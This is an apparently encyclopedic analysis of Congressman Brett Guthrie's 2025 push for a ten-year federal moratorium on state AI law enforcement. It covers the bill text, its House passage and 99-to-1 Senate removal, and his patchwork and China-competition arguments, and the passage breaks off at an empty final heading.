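# Brett Guthrie's case for overriding state AI laws

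## Guthrie, the moratorium and what became of it

Brett Guthrie is a Republican congressman from Kentucky who chairs the US House Committee on Energy and Commerce. In May 2025 he released a draft section of the Republican budget bill that would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing most laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The House passed the bill with this ban, usually called the moratorium. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and it never became law. Guthrie continued to argue for a single set of federal AI rules.

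### The chairman and his committee

According to the Office of Congressman Brett Guthrie's *Biography*, Guthrie graduated from West Point in 1987, served as a field artillery officer and then joined Trace Die Cast, a manufacturing business his father had started in Bowling Green. He won a seat in the Kentucky Senate in 1998 and one in the US House in 2008. In December 2024, House Republicans chose him to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee. His statement that day, in the Office of Congressman Brett Guthrie's *Guthrie Elected as Chair of the House Energy & Commerce Committee* (2024), listed among his aims keeping America "the world leader in technological innovation", lowering energy prices and keeping children safe online.

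The committee covers energy, the environment, health care, telecommunications and consumer product safety. AI affects nearly all of these, so a federal law binding the companies that build or sell it would very probably have to go through the committee. The chairman largely decides which bills the committee takes up, and he presides at the markup, the session where members amend a draft and vote on it.

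### Preemption, reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, as the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. Congress usually preempts state rules by writing a federal rule to replace them. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without, for the time being, putting anything in their place. In *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, the policy analyst Cobun Zweifel-Keegan therefore called the idea a fallback for when Congress cannot agree on preemptive rules of its own.

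Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium into a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so they could pass the bill without any Democrats, whereas an ordinary AI bill would have needed at least seven. Congress starts the reconciliation process by giving its committees savings targets, and the target for Energy and Commerce was $880 billion over ten years.

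The Senate limits what a bill passed under this lower threshold may contain. Under the Byrd rule, a senator can object to a provision that changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy aim, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington. The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the Senate parliamentarian. If the officer upholds it, the provision's supporters need 60 votes to keep the provision in the bill.

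Section 43201 opened by giving the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. The drafters put the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in subsection (c) of the same section. The moratorium would have been easy to attack on its own, but this placement let supporters say that it protected the federal spending.

### What the text covered

For ten years after the bill became law, the draft would have barred any state or "political subdivision" (a city, county or other local body) from enforcing any law or regulation "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban covered existing laws as well as new ones. Contrary to some press accounts, legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but no state or local body could have enforced them until the ten years ended.

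Section 43201 of *H.R. 1*, as the U.S. House of Representatives passed it, defined AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems broadly but did not define "regulating". It defined an AI model as a software component that implements AI and uses computation, statistics or machine learning to turn a given set of inputs into outputs. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. An automated decision system was a computational process, drawn from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, whose "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, serves "to materially influence or replace human decision making".

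That last definition does not require any AI. It covers a credit score built with ordinary statistics or a formula that ranks apartment applicants. The moratorium would have applied to a state law aimed specifically at such scores, even if the software behind them was decades old.

The bill then listed what states could still enforce. One exemption covered a law meeting these conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so that people adopt AI more easily.
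- It places no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or taxation, for instance) unless federal law imposes the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on other systems that do comparable work.
- It charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs and falls equally on comparable systems without AI.

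Early readers thought a state law could escape the moratorium by meeting any one of these conditions. Covington's summary joined them with "or". Zweifel-Keegan, who complained of "double-negative nested exceptions to exceptions", concluded that technology-neutral laws on civil rights, consumer protection and privacy might survive. But the text the House passed joins the conditions with "and". Read literally, it required a law to meet all of them, which a civil rights statute would not do because its primary purpose is not to help people deploy AI.

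Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the moratorium's main defender in committee, addressed this worry at a hearing on 21 May. According to the IAPP, he said states could still use their laws against fraud and deception as long as those laws did not target AI specifically. On that view, a general fraud law does not "regulate" AI, so it needs no exemption. This reading is sensible and probably the one the drafters intended, but the moratorium did not define "regulate", so a great deal would depend on how a judge understood the word.

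Zweifel-Keegan thought the moratorium would clearly affect the Colorado AI Act, which focuses on high-risk AI systems, and the automated-decision provisions that most of the 19 state privacy laws then contained. He was less sure about rules on a state government's own use of AI and Illinois's law on biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans.

The wording changed between the committee and the House floor. The ban now covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, but only AI "entered into interstate commerce". The new phrase echoes the Commerce Clause, the part of the Constitution that gives Congress power over trade among the states. It would have left few commercial products outside the ban, since almost all of them cross state lines. Another addition limited the ban to a state's own laws and those of its local governments, which on its face left state officials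 free to enforce federal law.

The most important change was a new exemption for any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the revisions followed talks with consumer protection groups and were important for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material. States could therefore have kept prosecuting people under criminal deepfake laws, but the exemption would not have protected laws that relied on civil fines or private lawsuits.

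### Where the idea came from

Guthrie told a Privacy Daily reporter that the moratorium's language came from Obernolte and members of the House AI Task Force, a bipartisan group that Obernolte had co-led (*House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*).

Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, traces the idea behind the moratorium to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" during which Congress would hold off new AI rules. His model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access for an initial three years. R Street later repeated the proposal in comments to Guthrie's committee. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was using the phrase by early May 2025,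 when he asked technology executives at a hearing whether they would support a ten-year learning period.

Thierer had wanted to limit burdensome new federal mandates as well as state ones, but section 43201(c), as it reached the House, bound only the states and left Congress free to regulate. In a post during the week of the markup, Thierer also described the moratorium as a pause on new state laws, but the bill's text did not distinguish between new and existing laws.

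### Passage through the House

Guthrie released the text on Sunday, 11 May 2025, and two days later the committee began a markup that ran for 26 hours. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, its senior Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the committee rejected the amendment by 24 votes to 29. In the next vote, it sent the whole communications section, which also covered a large auction of radio spectrum, to the Budget Committee by 29 votes to 24. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) records both counts, though some reports wrongly give the Pallone count as the vote to advance the text.

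The full House never voted on the moratorium by itself. The Rules Committee rejected an attempt by Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to strike it before the bill reached the floor. The committee then sent the bill forward under a closed rule, which allows no floor amendments. Under the committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R.1) to Provide for Reconciliation* (2025), the last revisions to the text took effect without a separate vote. On 22 May the House passed the entire tax and spending package by 215 to 214.

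That result is hard to read as an endorsement of the moratorium, because at least one member who voted for the bill did not know the provision was in it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on 3 June that she "would have voted NO" had she known, PolitiFact reported. The bill passed by one vote, so a no from her alone would have reversed the outcome.

### The Senate versions and the 99 to 1 vote

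Cruz's committee released a rewritten provision on 5 June. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the text, which moved the moratorium into the law governing the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, through which the federal government pays states to extend internet service. Cruz presented the moratorium as a funding condition under which states that wanted the money could not enforce their AI laws.

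Senators also disagreed about how much money was at stake. Senate Republicans said the condition applied to states seeking a share of $500 million in new funds, according to Built In's *What Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Means for AI Regulation* (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, put the figure at the program's full $42.45 billion. She argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text let the federal government take back money it had already committed to states and reissue it with the AI condition attached. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought the draft bound every state, even those that took no broadband money, but acknowledged that this reading was largely unconfirmed.

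The parliamentarian ruled that the rewritten moratorium did not break the Byrd rule, which removed the procedural obstacle commentators had pointed to since May. The remaining obstacle was political opposition from many Republicans outside Washington, including 17 governors, who wanted states to keep the power to protect their own residents.

Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium from the start. Under the terms described in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025), the pause would shrink to five years, and states could keep laws protecting children and measures like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice. Critics noticed that states could still have lost the power to enforce a rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate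 burden" on AI systems. Blackburn dropped the deal on Monday, 30 June, citing "problems with the language", and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision.

The Senate voted after 4 a.m. the next day, 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep the moratorium. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, the House accepted the Senate's version 218 to 214 on 3 July, and President Trump signed it on 4 July.

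Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the Senate's decision "a clear rejection" of federal efforts to impose the moratorium. The vote did end this moratorium, but far fewer than 99 senators opposed preemption. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium after losing his compromise the night before, and he maintained that the deal would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. Even Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that fought the moratorium, said that it had looked as if it could survive just hours earlier.

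The idea returned in November 2025, when Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on AI, and in December he signed an executive order toward that end (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In June 2026 Obernolte released a discussion draft of a federal AI law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trahan had spoken in favor of Pallone's amendment at the markup a year before.

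## The argument against fifty sets of state rules

Guthrie set out his case against state AI laws in an opening statement for a subcommittee hearing on 21 May 2025, the day before the House passed the moratorium. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and vice chairman of the full committee, read the statement for him because Guthrie had been in the Rules Committee for most of the night. The transcript in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026) records the statement as Joyce spoke it, including a line that refers to "Chairman Guthrie". Guthrie arrived later and questioned the witnesses.

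Much of the statement concerns what he calls the patchwork, meaning state AI laws that differ from one another. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Since January, legislators across the United States had introduced over 1,000 AI bills.
2. These bills vary widely in their definitions, requirements, enforcement and scope.
3. Start-ups and small businesses would struggle more than large companies to follow 50 sets of rules.
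4. A national framework would give everyone clarity and consistency.

To justify overriding the states, the argument also needs an unstated premise, that nothing short of a national rule would solve the problem.

### Bills and laws

The figure of 1,000 bills is about right. The Washington Times (2025) traced it to an analysis the committee had reviewed. However, it gave the period as the last calendar year and said the bills were "largely" at the state level. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 634 state AI bills in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. Most legislatures finish their sessions by July, so Guthrie's "since January" is more plausible than the last calendar year.

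But companies only have to obey bills that become law, and few of these did. States enacted 144 of the 1,208, about 12 percent. That was still many more than the 99 they enacted in 2024. The growth then stopped, at least for a while. Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier.

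The total also depends heavily on what counts as an AI bill. The National Conference of State Legislatures found 589 bills aimed at the private sector in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found only 210 that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or use AI. In that report's breakdown, comprehensive AI bills made up about 2 percent and bills on frontier or foundation models about 3 percent.

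Many of the rest concerned government itself. The University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) counted 223 bills on public-sector governance, its largest theme, and 113 on consumer protection. Opponents of the moratorium also used a doubtful figure. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, told the hearing that about half of all proposed state legislation dealt with deepfakes, but the Florida count includes only 64 bills on deepfakes and biometrics together.

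Guthrie could fairly reply that bills matter before they pass. Adam Thierer, the R Street fellow who had first proposed the moratorium, asked the committee to imagine an entrepreneur planning a new application while hundreds of possible definitions and liabilities were pending. An investor may well hold back because of a bill that later dies. Still, this uncertainty costs much less than complying with a thousand laws would.

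### Different rules and conflicting rules

Two laws can differ without conflicting. They conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. If one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another requires it within three, a company can satisfy both by reporting within three. A more common problem falls between these two cases, when each state requires its own form, audit or legal analysis.

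As evidence of that more mundane problem, Thierer said that Colorado officials had struggled to define "developer", "deployer" and "consequential decision" in their own statute, and that state bills defined "artificial intelligence" differently. If a product counts as AI in one state and as ordinary software in another, its maker needs legal advice in both.

Outright conflict between state laws is harder to find. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, reviewed the 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024 and found that most were narrow. Twenty-two states had banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and 17 had restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Many other laws set up study bodies or funded research, and so regulated almost no one. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that the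 feared chaos of conflicting rules "has not materialized", though they thought it still could.

They wrote in September 2025, before the main laws on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) took effect. Three large states now have such laws. The Paypers, a payments news outlet, describes all three in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster covers the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Colorado's AI Act instead regulates the use of AI in decisions about people.

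| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
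| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Developers and users of AI that helps decide on jobs, housing, health care or education | Document systems, assess their impact, take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Postponed to 30 June 2026, and in dispute in court by October |

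The first three laws are converging. A developer that publishes one thorough framework, reports serious incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor for Illinois probably meets most of the requirements of all three, although the laws may still define a reportable incident differently. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, argues that states like these are more likely to produce a de facto national standard than a patchwork. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which advocates both state and federal safety laws. The RAISE Act would support the argument much better than Knapp's New York example, a rule on disclosing AI-generated performers in advertisements.

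Convergence has a drawback, however, because when companies follow the strictest version of each rule everywhere, a few legislatures end up regulating the whole country. Several Republicans have objected to this, saying that California and New York should not decide national AI policy. Their complaint is serious, but it differs from Guthrie's, which is about having 50 sets of rules. State laws fit that description less as they move closer to a single standard.

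Colorado's law fits his description better. It places broad duties on companies before anyone has shown harm, and even Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed it, came to support a federal moratorium. Guthrie pointed out at the hearing that the governors of Connecticut and California had also raised concerns about AI bills in their states, and that Virginia's governor had vetoed one. He took this as a sign that state regulation was going too far. But a veto also keeps a bill from adding to the patchwork. Texas scaled back a similar bill before passing it, and as of September 2025 no other state had copied Colorado. Colorado's legislators postponed the law because they couldn't agree on revisions, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a continuing court fight over it in October 2026.

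### Who pays

The third premise is the most convincing economically. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs roughly the same legal analysis whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Guthrie mentioned a study that put the cost of meeting one requirement of the European Union's AI Act at €330,000, or about $350,000 by his conversion. That would be 35 percent of annual revenue for a firm with $1 million in revenue and 0.035 percent for a firm with $1 billion.

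Marc Bhargava, an investor at the venture capital firm General Catalyst, founded a digital-asset company that had to follow different rules in different states. He said it struggled against a larger rival because it lacked the lawyers to check each state's rules. Large technology companies, he said, have "buildings full of lawyers".

His example came from finance, though, and Guthrie's came from Europe. Nobody at the hearing had a figure for state AI laws. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who had voted against his state's AI Act as a legislator, asked Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce for data on what a patchwork of state laws would cost. Heather, who supported the moratorium, repeated the European estimate but conceded that he did not know of good data on the cost of complying with Colorado's law, since these laws were not necessarily being enforced yet. The day before, Keesing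 and Sunderland (2025), in *Critical Questions for the House Hearing Examining a Federal Restriction*, had urged members to ask for verifiable cases in which a state AI law had put a start-up out of business or halted a product, but no witness gave one.

Supporters of preemption still rely on analogy. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" based on experience with other digital technologies. That experience is relevant, but Congress cannot use it to determine how much state AI laws cost or whether that cost exceeds the harm they prevent.

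Exempting small firms is a less drastic way to protect them. The $500 million revenue threshold in New York's RAISE Act excludes the two people in a garage whom Guthrie and Obernolte both invoked. Kak added that small businesses buy AI as well as build it, and that the moratorium would leave them with less protection against sellers who exaggerate what their products can do.

### Agreement on the problem, disagreement on the cure

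Several Democrats accepted much of this argument but still opposed the moratorium. Lori Trahan told the hearing that differing state laws were "not good for innovation, for business, or consumers", but she thought a moratorium would give Congress another reason to delay. Ted Lieu of California, who had led the House AI Task Force with Obernolte, said it was unwise for 50 states to have hundreds of different AI regulations. But he told IT Brew that he was against "preempting with nothing" (*How House Republicans are trying to modernize the Commerce Department*, 2025). Scott Peters, another California Democrat, supported federal preemption but thought ten years was too long, S&P Global (2025) reported from the markup.

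So the dispute was mostly about the remedy. In his statement, Guthrie argues for a national framework, whereas the moratorium would have made the states uniform by leaving most of their AI laws unenforced. One can accept the whole argument about the patchwork of state laws and still think the moratorium a poor remedy. Trahan's later conduct supports this. The draft she wrote with Obernolte in 2026 would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and it also included federal rules.

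Uniformity could also come from the states themselves. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, told the IAPP that many state legislators were already working together to limit the patchwork. Industry can also handle some variation in the rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that carmakers learned to work under two emissions standards, one for California and one for everyone else, but would not accept more. By that comparison, the frontier laws of 2026 look tolerable, but five or six Colorado-style acts with different definitions would not.

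### The federal government as a customer

Guthrie's second argument is that state laws could affect what the federal government can buy. If they hold AI companies back, the statement says, tools that federal agencies need "might simply never be built", or companies will charge the taxpayer more for them. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan summed up the reasoning for IT Brew: "You can't buy things that aren't on the market." At the markup the week before the statement, Guthrie had described the moratorium as a guardrail to protect the bill's $500 million investment in AI for the Department of Commerce.

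Obernolte told the same outlet that federal agencies would themselves have to deal with 50 different state approaches. This version of the argument is weaker than Guthrie's, because states generally cannot regulate federal agencies directly. Guthrie's version describes a real mechanism. The bill told the department to buy commercial AI, so costs that state laws impose on commercial products could raise the price the federal government pays.

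The moratorium was broader than the stated worry justified. It covered chatbots for teenagers and software that sets apartment rents, which the Department of Commerce had no evident plans to buy. A clause protecting products sold to federal agencies would have dealt with the worry. Lieu said the department could modernize without a ten-year moratorium.

Critics concluded that the purchase was included to satisfy the Byrd rule's budgetary test. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights saw "no real link" between the purchase and the moratorium, and called the arrangement an attempt to pass that test. Zweifel-Keegan, a more neutral observer, also thought supporters needed the argument because the moratorium would not survive without a meaningful tie to the budget.

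Weil (2025), a law professor, argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that the preemption provision did not belong in a reconciliation bill. A provision with no direct budgetary effect can stay in such a bill if it is a necessary term or condition of one that has such an effect. Weil thought it absurd to call a decade of preemption a necessary condition of updating one department's computers. Weil also noted that in 2021 the Senate parliamentarian had advised against including a minimum wage increase, even though it would plainly have changed federal spending, because those effects were incidental to a change in labor policy.

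Obernolte gave the hearing a more innocent explanation. He said Republicans had wanted to bring AI's productivity gains to the government and then realized that state laws would interfere. That may be true, but Ted Cruz's Senate rewrite tied the provision to broadband grants instead, which suggests that supporters cared much more about the moratorium than about the purchase. The parliamentarian's ruling cleared Cruz's version, so it does not settle whether the original link to the purchase would have passed.

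### Kentucky's own law

The moratorium reached well beyond the problem Guthrie described, as a law in his home state of Kentucky shows. On 24 March 2025, seven weeks before Guthrie released the draft, Kentucky's governor signed Senate Bill 4, sponsored by Republican Amanda Mays Bledsoe. Byte Back's *Kentucky Enacts Far-Reaching Bill on State Use of AI* called it perhaps the most far-reaching law in the country on a state's own use of AI.

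The main provisions are in the Kentucky General Assembly's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*. The state's technology office must keep a registry of the generative and high-risk AI systems that agencies use. An agency must tell the public when AI helps make a decision about a resident or business, explain how much humans were involved, and offer a way to appeal a consequential decision. The agency may give a system only the data that system needs, and it may not let a high-risk system make a consequential decision until the agency has a policy for managing the risks, including bias.

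Kentucky's law restricts how agencies may use AI. Whether the state could have kept enforcing it depends on the House text, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025). The ban covered only systems that had entered interstate commerce. A system bought from an out-of-state vendor clearly had, but one the state built for itself might not have.

The law would then have needed to meet all three conditions of the main exemption, but it meets only the one on fees, since its provisions on agency use charge none. It fails another because its primary purpose is oversight rather than helping people deploy AI. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Bill 4* (2025) is titled an act "relating to protection of information". It fails the third because it places documentation and data-handling requirements specifically on AI.

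Some early readers took the conditions to be joined by "or". That reading would have exempted Kentucky's law, but also every other state AI law that charges no fee, leaving the moratorium almost nothing to block. The separate exemption for criminal penalties would not have covered these provisions either, because they impose none.

Read literally, the moratorium would have blocked enforcement, at least for AI the state bought from elsewhere. Kentucky's best defense would have been that a state managing its own agencies is not "enforcing" a regulation of AI. A court might have agreed, because judges usually want clear language before they let Congress dictate how a state runs its own offices. If the court had disagreed, agencies could still have followed the rules voluntarily, but the technology office could not have forced them to.

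The patchwork argument gives little reason for that result. Kentucky's rules bind Kentucky's agencies. A vendor may have to supply some documentation, as it would for any demanding customer, but a start-up that does not sell to the state can ignore the rules. In the Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Senate Passes Bledsoe’s Bill Establishing an AI Framework for State Government* (2025), Bledsoe herself called her bill a great start for the public sector and asked Congress to write a framework for the private sector.

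## The argument from competition with China, and the case for light regulation

Guthrie's other main argument is that state AI laws would help China. He set it out most fully in *Dominance, Deployment, and Safeguards*, an essay for the Orrin G. Hatch Foundation's 2025 policy review. In it he attacks a patchwork of state laws but never mentions the moratorium, which the Senate had already removed. Perhaps he was being tactful, since Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to strike the moratorium, wrote the volume's introduction, according to Utah Policy's *Hatch Foundation releases 2025 Policy Review on artificial intelligence*.

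Guthrie describes his committee's approach to AI as having three pillars. Dominance means that American companies develop AI, use it at scale and export it, so that other countries build on American technology. Deployment covers the power plants and broadband networks that AI needs, and the use of AI in fields such as health care, driving and telecommunications. Safeguards are narrow protections against new harms.

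A week before the Senate vote, Guthrie told a Media Institute luncheon that America already had the brainpower and capital needed to beat China, but still needed the energy and the right regulation (Blume, 2025, *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium*). He had said much the same in his *Opening Statement* (2025) at a full committee hearing in April 2025.

State AI laws are therefore only part of one item on his list, and he has also worked on energy. In June 2026 he wanted to write into law a pledge that companies pay for their own power, according to *Guthrie doubles down on data center energy legislation* (Quiñones, 2026). In November he remained firmly opposed to a pause on data center development as calls for one grew, according to *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026). His position is consistent, since a pause would limit computing power directly and most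 state AI laws would not.

Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, replied in April that Republicans were hurting America's chances in the AI race they said they wanted to win. He said Trump's tariffs had raised the price of steel, aluminum and chips (the committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence*, 2025). He added that Trump had threatened to repeal the CHIPS and Science Act, which put $52 billion into American semiconductor production, and that House Republicans were preparing to end tax credits for new electricity generation. Any of these could plausibly affect American AI more than a state disclosure rule does.

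Guthrie argues that the country that leads in AI will set the world's technical standards, and that China is close behind the United States. He says heavy regulation has held Europe back, and that a patchwork of state laws "would have the same effect" in America.

### Leading in AI and setting the standards

Guthrie credits much of his thinking about China to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. After hearing Schmidt speak about a book he wrote with Henry Kissinger, Guthrie concluded that winning the AI contest was as important as keeping the dollar as the world's reserve currency.

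Guthrie specifically fears dependence on a rival's AI. In the essay he recalls how China gained a hold over telecommunications equipment and critical minerals, and he warns that AI could become a similar "strategic chokehold". In April he mentioned a Chinese medical device that contained a hidden link to a university in Beijing. These worries are reasonable, and members of both parties share them.

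But leading in AI and setting standards for it are less closely connected than Guthrie suggests. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told the House Energy and Commerce Committee in May 2025 that South Korea, Canada and Brazil were considering the European Union's approach to regulating AI. Yet by his count, Europe had produced three leading foundation models in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China.

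Technical standards, unlike legal ones, spread through the products people adopt, which are not always the most capable. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an article on why American models have pulled ahead again, notes that Chinese developers have had an advantage in open-source release and running costs. A cheap model that anyone can download may become a standard in many countries even if an American model beats it on every test.

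### How close China is

In the essay, Guthrie says many Chinese companies have technology "nearly at parity" with that of American ones. Whether this is right depends on how one measures the gap.

The American lead over China in AI looks small when measured as a percentage difference in test scores. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent.

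The gap is more noticeable when measured in time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind.

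Both kinds of figure can be right, because when most good models score near the top of a test, one that is eight months behind may trail by only a few points. Harder tests spread the scores out again. In late October 2026, the rating firm Artificial Analysis added more difficult software, science and reasoning tasks to its index. 祁 reports that the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, then scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, 28 percent lower. The Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version of the index and twelfth on the new one.

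British and American government testers also found that an earlier Kimi model performed well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The claim that China was "nearly at parity" was defensible on the scores many people were quoting, but by December 2026 it overstated China's position on the hardest tasks. The United States could still lose a lead of seven or eight months, and Guthrie could fairly say that this is reason enough for caution.

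It is less clear that state laws much affect the size of the lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and blames export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the output of another). State regulation of American companies is not among these causes.

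### Europe as the warning

In April 2025 Guthrie called Europe an example of "what not to do". He said the European and American economies were about the same size in 2008, and that the American one had since become about 80 percent larger. In May he put the figure at 75 percent and acknowledged that Europe's privacy law was only part of the explanation, though "a big part".

This comparison is weak evidence. The EU's AI Act was still coming into effect in 2025, so it cannot explain a gap that had been growing since 2008. Starting in 2008 also exaggerates the gap, because the euro was unusually strong against the dollar that year.

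Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat, pointed to other causes at the May hearing. She said America had spent heavily on basic science, welcomed skilled immigrants and made bankruptcy easier on founders who fail. Marc Bhargava, the General Catalyst investor, agreed that "a plethora of factors" had held Europe back and mentioned its 24 official languages.

Bhargava still thought regulation was one of those factors, and his examples are better evidence than comparing whole economies. He objected to a European requirement that datasets be "free of errors", since he had probably never seen such a dataset in over a decade in technology. European companies that his firm had backed sent auditors material on three models, then waited more than a year without a real answer. Adam Thierer of R Street cited a Wall Street Journal report that European businesses spend 40 percent of their information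 technology budgets complying with regulations.

European governments have since conceded part of the point. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay suggests that not everyone thought companies could follow the rules easily. But it also means companies have not yet had to follow them, so complying with these duties cannot have put European AI behind. At most, investors stayed away because they expected the rules.

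The comparison with China is also awkward for Guthrie because China regulates AI too. At the hearing he worried that America might send each algorithm to an agency like the Food and Drug Administration for approval "while China is just turning them out". Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, described Chinese rules from 2023 on generative AI, which exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Guthrie writes in the essay that China's top-down control of its industry has some advantages, though he thinks free markets work better in the long run. If China can catch up while its government controls so much, what the rules require probably matters more than how many there are.

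### From Europe to the states

Guthrie makes the final step of the argument in one sentence of the essay, and he names no state law there. State laws would have to resemble European law to have the effect he thinks it has had. Heather told the May hearing that proposals in Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia echoed the EU's approach. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute disagreed about Colorado, describing its act as basic disclosure and impact assessments.

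California's law on frontier developers offers a first, rather easy test of whether state regulation threatens America's lead over China. It has been in force since January 2026 in the state where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters. These companies made the three highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index in December. Chinese developers appeared to be catching up in the spring and falling back in the autumn, with the same California law in force throughout. Nothing here suggests that the law ended America's lead.

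However, we can learn little from this evidence about heavier state rules. California's law imposes fairly light duties, and it is the only one of the main state laws that was clearly in force throughout 2026. Nobody has yet seen several demanding state laws operate together for a few years. We also cannot observe how fast American companies would have moved in 2026 without California's law.

Scores for the best models also fail to capture part of Guthrie's concern. A law on AI in hiring or housing could leave those scores unchanged and still ruin a small company that builds on someone else's model. His prediction about burdensome state laws is therefore untested and may be right, but it is much weaker as a reason to stop enforcing the laws states already have.

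### What light-touch regulation means

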